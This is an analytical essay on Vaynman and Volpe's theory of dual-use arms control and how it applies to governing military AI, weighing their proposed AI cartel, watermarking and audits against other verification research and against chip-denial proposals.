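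The episodes are also unevenly spread across the zones. Sixteen are in the disclosure-constraint zone, where the evidence on how states restrict inspections is broadest. Only two are in the permissive zone, and both involve American and Soviet strategic technology, so they are weak evidence of how other rivals would behave.

Vaynman and Volpe rated both the technologies and the outcomes. They published their codebook and case studies, so other scholars can challenge individual ratings. In a stricter test, outsiders would rate the technologies without knowing which ones states had managed to limit.

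Vaynman and Volpe hold politics constant to isolate the effect of technology, and they don't claim that technology determines whether states cooperate. Power can override both constraints, as it did after the First World War, when Germany had to admit the victors' inspectors into its industry. Many factories there could make both civilian and military goods, and one firm produced artillery under the guise of railway work. Vaynman and Volpe sensibly code three episodes as neutral because victors imposed the limits on defeated countries.

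Politics can also undo an agreement that technology permits. Long-range missiles are still in the permissive zone, but New START has expired without a replacement. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery similarly argues that new technologies do not independently help or hinder the spread of nuclear weapons. His subject is narrower than Vaynman and Volpe's, but his argument is a reason not to read their zones as forecasts.

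Vaynman and Volpe's choice of cases also limits how far the theory applies. They exclude any technology that cannot itself be a weapon or carry one. This rules out components, technologies that enable or improve other weapons, support systems and means of production, and so excludes semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers. They reason that states have had little to gain from limiting such technologies, so the absence of a treaty is weak evidence about monitoring. Most of these technologies would also fall in the dead zone, so including them would make the theory look stronger than it is.

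Excluding enabling technologies is a fair way to avoid inflating the results, but it leaves the theory untested on them. The article still ends by extending the dead zone to AI, which Vaynman and Volpe describe as an enabling technology. They also write that no international agreement limits the excluded technologies. Yet they count the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of states coordinate their export controls, as an agreement on early drones. Its control lists also cover some computers and semiconductor equipment, so by the standard they apply to drones, some enabling technologies are already under a form of arms control.

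Other researchers disagree most directly with the idea of a dead zone when they write about space, though they were not replying to Vaynman and Volpe. The Aerospace Corporation (2024), an American nonprofit that advises the government on space, concluded that states could verify space agreements with new tracking technology and data from private observers. It also suggested limiting dangerous behavior instead of counting dangerous systems. The Secure World Foundation (2024), which works on space policy, was more cautious and judged that any verifiable agreement would need both political and technical progress.

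Vaynman and Volpe also recommend limits on behavior for technologies in the dead zone, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A state can often see that a satellite has approached another one without knowing what the satellite was built to do. They acknowledge the drawback that states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

### Better monitoring, better spying

The theory holds the quality of monitoring constant, so it leaves out changes such as better tracking of satellites. Two years earlier, in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), published in the *Texas National Security Review*, Vaynman had asked whether new technology would make arms control easier by improving monitoring. The article won the Janne Nolan prize, which the Kissinger Center at SAIS sponsored, according to the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2021).

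Vaynman argues that new technology sometimes will not make arms control easier, because of the transparency-security trade-off. She assesses a technology by three factors: how it changes what a state can learn on its own, how far it lets states demonstrate control over the information that monitoring collects, and whether it makes weapons easier to hide. She applies these factors to small satellites, drones, AI and 3D printing.

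The X-ray device at the Soviet missile plant is an older example of such control. A drone with an unrestricted camera could check the same plant but would also record everything around it. 3D printing could make concealment easier if it let a state produce weapon parts in an ordinary workshop.

Small satellites have already changed what outsiders can see. Planet, a private company with more than 200 of them, supplied the images that revealed new Chinese missile silos, according to Good Authority, a website where political scientists write about current events. Such images make it harder to hide a large weapons program, and they don't require the consent of the government being observed. But a military planner can also use them to choose targets, and China had no control over what the satellites recorded.

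Together, the two articles suggest that better cameras will be most useful for monitoring things that look military from above, such as silos and warships, which states could often monitor already. They will help much less with technologies in the dead zone. A daily photograph of a laboratory or a satellite factory shows that it exists and perhaps how busy it is, but not whether its products are meant for war.

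States could also volunteer evidence. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, proposes "demonstrative verification", in which a state shows its restraint without a treaty, through open data and widely available monitoring tools. This would ease the disclosure constraint, since the state would choose what to reveal. But that choice might also lead a suspicious rival to wonder what the state had left out, especially if the forbidden weapon looked just like a permitted civilian product.

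## What does she conclude about governing AI, and does it hold?

AI is an extreme case of a weapon that resembles a permitted civilian product, because the same model can do office work and help plan an attack. In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe concluded that states could not verify limits on military AI. In 2025 they proposed that the leading states and companies keep military AI recognizable, so that limits on particular weapons would stay possible. Their 2023 conclusion is persuasive for AI inside weapons but less so for the data centers where companies train models. Their 2025 proposal depends on conditions that seem less likely to hold in 2026 than when they made it.

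### AI in the dead zone

At the end of "Dual Use Deception", Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They expect any sign of a military purpose to lie in a system's source code, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings. They also expect AI to spread through the armed forces and the economy by enabling other technologies. States would therefore refuse access, fearing that even a little information about an algorithm might reveal something about other weapons or commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe think this obstacle would remain even after states understood what AI could do.

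They suggested that states limit behavior instead of capabilities. A government would then look for the effects of a rival's actions and would not need to know which systems the rival owned. They gave no example of such a rule for AI, and some important rules would still be hard to check. For instance, governments could promise to keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a rival could not see from outside how much an officer had relied on AI.

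The conclusion about AI is an extrapolation, since the 2023 data exclude enabling technologies and Vaynman and Volpe did not rate AI as they rated the 24 weapons technologies. The nearest cases in the data, cyber weapons and drones, fit the forecast, and so does the lack of an AI agreement since then. Ferguson (2026), writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June, saw little sign of AI arms control between the United States and China. But political rivalry alone could explain the lack of an agreement.

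### From limiting AI to marking it

Vaynman and Volpe set out a fuller position in September 2025 in "Competition and Collusion", their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Perry World House and RAND, an American research organization, commissioned the volume. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Vaynman and Volpe define as highly autonomous AI that can match or surpass people at most economically valuable work. They assume AGI could arrive by the early to mid-2030s, but they also apply their argument to existing AI. The chapter appears to be Vaynman's latest publication on the subject.

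Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI". Nuclear inspections expose little beyond nuclear technology, but inspectors of a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks) would probably need to see its algorithms, training data and how its owner used it. They cite Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who had argued against the nuclear approach that June in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

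Vaynman and Volpe focus instead on how AI affects other weapons. They argue that an enabling technology can make military equipment easier or harder to distinguish from civilian equipment. They say the internal combustion engine and stealth made it easier, while digital computing and advanced manufacturing made it harder. They cite their 2023 study for this pattern, but that study excluded propulsion, stealth and manufacturing methods as cases. It traces how platforms such as drones changed over time but does not measure how much any enabling technology contributed.

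They expect AI to make civilian and military uses harder to tell apart in two ways. First, it speeds up conversion, because retraining software takes less time than rebuilding a factory. A network of drones that monitors crops could switch to battlefield reconnaissance, perhaps within hours. Second, AI removes physical clues. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so a cargo ship with AI navigation and added missile launchers could pass for an ordinary merchant vessel. The ship example is less alarming than the drone example, since someone still has to obtain and install the launchers.

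Policy could make the line clearer again. Vaynman and Volpe's main precedent is the separation of missiles from space rockets. But the superpowers moved their missiles into silos to protect them, and the clearer distinction was a side effect. A separation that armed forces want for their own reasons is likely to last longer than one that costs them money or makes their systems perform worse.

### The AI cartel

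Vaynman and Volpe doubt that one dominant power could impose such a separation. In their view, AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need rare materials or specialized factories, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have produced competitive models despite American restrictions on chips. They also consider a pact between the United States and China too narrow, because the European Union and others have significant capabilities and private companies may have as much say as states in how AI spreads.

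Their alternative is an AI cartel, a small coalition of leading states and companies with common standards for putting AI into weapons. Members would impose stricter rules on outsiders than on themselves. A country that wanted military AI or security guarantees from a member would have to adopt the standards. One model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and barred India from sensitive technology until 2008.

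The cartel would not itself limit any weapons. Its members would keep arming, but each would know more about what the others were building. Vaynman and Volpe think the leaders would benefit because visible weapons deter rivals, and because the leaders could still agree to limit a particular weapon if it became too dangerous or expensive.

They offer several preliminary ideas for marking military AI. Members could embed a watermark, a kind of cryptographic label, in every military system. They could use separate hardware, such as special chips, and keep military AI on networks with no connection to civilian ones. They could also require military systems to reach decisions in ways people can follow and check, which many civilian systems don't do. Regular audits would confirm that these features were present and working.

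Since companies lead the development of AI, the cartel would need them to join. Vaynman and Volpe expect them to do so mainly for commercial reasons, and they give three, each with a precedent:

- **Higher prices.** Wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for forestry, sells for more, and major retailers insist on it.
- **Fear of exclusion.** American chemical companies went along with the Chemical Weapons Convention because staying outside could have cost them $600 million a year.
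- **Government help.** The Kimberley Process certifies that rough diamonds have not financed rebel groups. Customs agencies across 86 countries provide enforcement that the diamond companies could not provide themselves.

These precedents all concern goods that companies sell across borders, but American and Chinese companies will not sell military AI to each other's armed forces. The Pentagon could make its own suppliers adopt a mark, but it could not use access to its market to influence Chinese suppliers. The commercial incentives are therefore weakest between the two rivals that most need reassurance about each other.

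The nuclear precedent has a similar weakness. The superpowers colluded to restrain other countries, and inspectors mainly visited those countries' civilian plants. The leading members of the AI cartel would have to mark their own military systems and open them to audit, which the NPT never required of the five nuclear-weapon states.

### The conditions in 2026

Vaynman and Volpe set out three conditions for the cartel in a footnote:

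1. The first state to reach AGI must not gain an advantage large enough to eliminate its adversaries.
2. States must not gain a large or lasting advantage by making their weapons harder to recognize.
3. The rules must not expose corporate information that would weaken members' strategic positions or create new vulnerabilities.

The first two conditions limit the temptation to cheat, which is the right-hand side of the inequality in Coe and Vaynman's model. The third keeps the trade-off between transparency and security mild. Vaynman and Volpe accept that a significant change in any of these conditions could make cooperation impossible. They also assume that the United States and China are close to technological parity, and that breakthroughs will be fairly visible because companies have commercial reasons to publicize them.

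The assumption about visibility now looks only partly right. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes how the American company Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic publicized the result, as Vaynman and Volpe would expect, but shared the model only with selected defenders. A government that knows a rival has a stronger model may still not know everything the model can do, or how long catching up would take.

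Parity between the United States and China is also in doubt. Dodge and Hochberg judge that China is behind in foundation models and in the hardware to run them. They do not measure the gap, and DeepSeek's success suggests that worse hardware need not mean much weaker models. Still, if Dodge and Hochberg are right, a lasting American lead is more plausible than Vaynman and Volpe assumed. A government that expects to stay ahead has less reason to join a cartel with its rival.

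Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to use their buying power to bring companies into the cartel. The Pentagon has used that power against Anthropic, which sought assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic sued over the designation. The dispute confirms that the government is a powerful customer. It also suggests that the current government would resist a cartel that gave companies a say in how the military uses AI.

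Vaynman and Volpe cite another Anthropic announcement as a sign of openness. In 2024 the company said it had deployed Claude in a top-secret environment, where the model was helping a nuclear security agency assess risks. But the announcement also shows that the government was using a commercial model for secret work. A cartel that required separate military systems would have to reverse that practice, which may become harder as commercial models improve.

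### Would the marks work?

Even if the conditions held, the marks would identify only the systems that members declared. A state that wanted to cheat would leave off the watermark, and its system would look civilian. Rivals who had learned to rely on the marks might be easier to fool. In their chapter, Vaynman and Volpe cite Iran, which had more trouble hiding its nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections. But nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium, while watermarking gives inspectors nothing comparable to look for in an unmarked system.

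An isolated network is a more promising mark than special chips or a requirement for explainable decisions. Armed forces have their own reason to keep one, because it protects military secrets from hackers, much as they had their own reason to put missiles in silos. Special chips may raise costs, and requiring explainable decisions may rule out the most capable models, so each member would be tempted to drop these features if it suspected that the others had.

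The audits could also bring back the disclosure constraint, which was Vaynman and Volpe's reason for rejecting an IAEA for AI. Auditors would examine military systems and the places where engineers develop them, which are more sensitive than the civilian plants that nuclear inspectors visit. An auditor who can follow how a targeting system reaches its decisions may also learn how to deceive it. The audits would still need a technical solution, although the volume's editors write that the proposal shifts the problem "from the technically intractable to the politically challenging".

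One possibility is an audit that reveals only whether the required feature is present, much like the X-ray device at the Soviet missile plant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tests of this kind, which would give only a yes-or-no answer on compliance.

### Could inspectors check AI without learning too much?

Researchers who study verification are more hopeful about such methods than Vaynman and Volpe. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) considers rules on training models with thousands of specialized chips. Each chip would contain a mechanism to help inspectors, such as an activity log that shows any tampering. Baker compares the secrecy problem to ones that nuclear powers solved. Under New START, for example, inspectors counted the warheads on an opened missile while a soft cover hid their design.

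Baker concludes that preparation could make secrecy concerns about AI as manageable as those in nuclear arms control. Engineers would first have to develop affordable inspection methods that protect secrets, and states would have to set up a limited system to expand later. Baker's conclusion therefore depends on tools that do not yet exist, and their absence is why Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic. They cite Baker's study as a useful starting point.

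In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centers but could after about five years of serious effort. States would install monitoring hardware in data centers and build a facility, checked by both sides, where computers could test compliance without revealing the underlying data. To make their conclusions more robust, Harack and colleagues assume that developers could train large models across many small sites and that armed forces would use AI for secret work. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) again argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing state or company secrets.

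Harack and colleagues largely agree with Vaynman and Volpe about weapons but can be more optimistic about data centers, partly because inspectors enforcing a rule on all large training runs would only need to check how much computing had taken place, not whether it was military or civilian. That eases the detection constraint but not the disclosure constraint, since one building may serve both businesses and intelligence agencies. Such a rule would also restrict valuable civilian work, which Vaynman and Volpe regard as a basic reason that states hesitate to limit dual-use technology.

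*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Vaynman's work to this problem. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size, without capping any. Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. Their demand for power and cooling makes them fairly visible, but a monitor who examined their chips and network traffic could learn how quickly a state can mobilize computing power and which sites do national security work.

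Vaynman had already argued that better monitoring can also make spying easier. Daley adds a political feedback loop. AI can extract secrets from harmless-looking compliance data, so a state hands over less of it. This leaves more doubt about whether the state is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. A better monitoring tool can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

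To slow this loop, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. Daley says it is conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state. The agreement would also fail if one side expected a lasting first-mover advantage, because that side would not want to warn its rival. Vaynman and Volpe's cartel has much the same weakness.

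### Denial or early restraint

In an article published by NIPP, Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether. Like Vaynman and Volpe, whom they do not cite, they regard AI as an enabling technology whose military and civilian forms look the same. They infer that China would cheat while American law would hold the United States to the rules. They want Washington to deny China advanced chips, cloud access to those chips, and the tools for making them.

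Dodge and Hochberg's argument challenges Vaynman and Volpe's claim that AI lacks choke points. They note that the United States and its allies control the most advanced chipmaking technology, and they cite estimates that such choke points have a half-life of five to ten years. But they also show serious gaps in the controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organizations sought access to such chips through the cloud. If the supply of chips is concentrated enough for the United States to deny them to China, that concentration could also help inspectors count them, at least until China makes enough of its own.

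In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) use "Dual Use Deception" to explain why a formal AI treaty would be difficult. They draw a more cooperative lesson from it than Dodge and Hochberg do from similar premises. They want AI companies, governments and weapons experts to agree on restraints before armed forces and laboratories depend on the technology. In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which Potter directs, brought together more than 100 people from these groups in California. The organizers later issued seven principles, including that humans must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

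Shaw and his co-authors agree with Vaynman and Volpe that time is short and that companies must take part, but they warn that a process run mainly by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy. The warning applies to any arrangement with stricter rules for outsiders, including the cartel, though they were not discussing it. The NPT offered civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament to countries without nuclear weapons. Vaynman and Volpe's cartel would offer outsiders military AI and security guarantees, which may attract allies but would mean little to countries that want neither.
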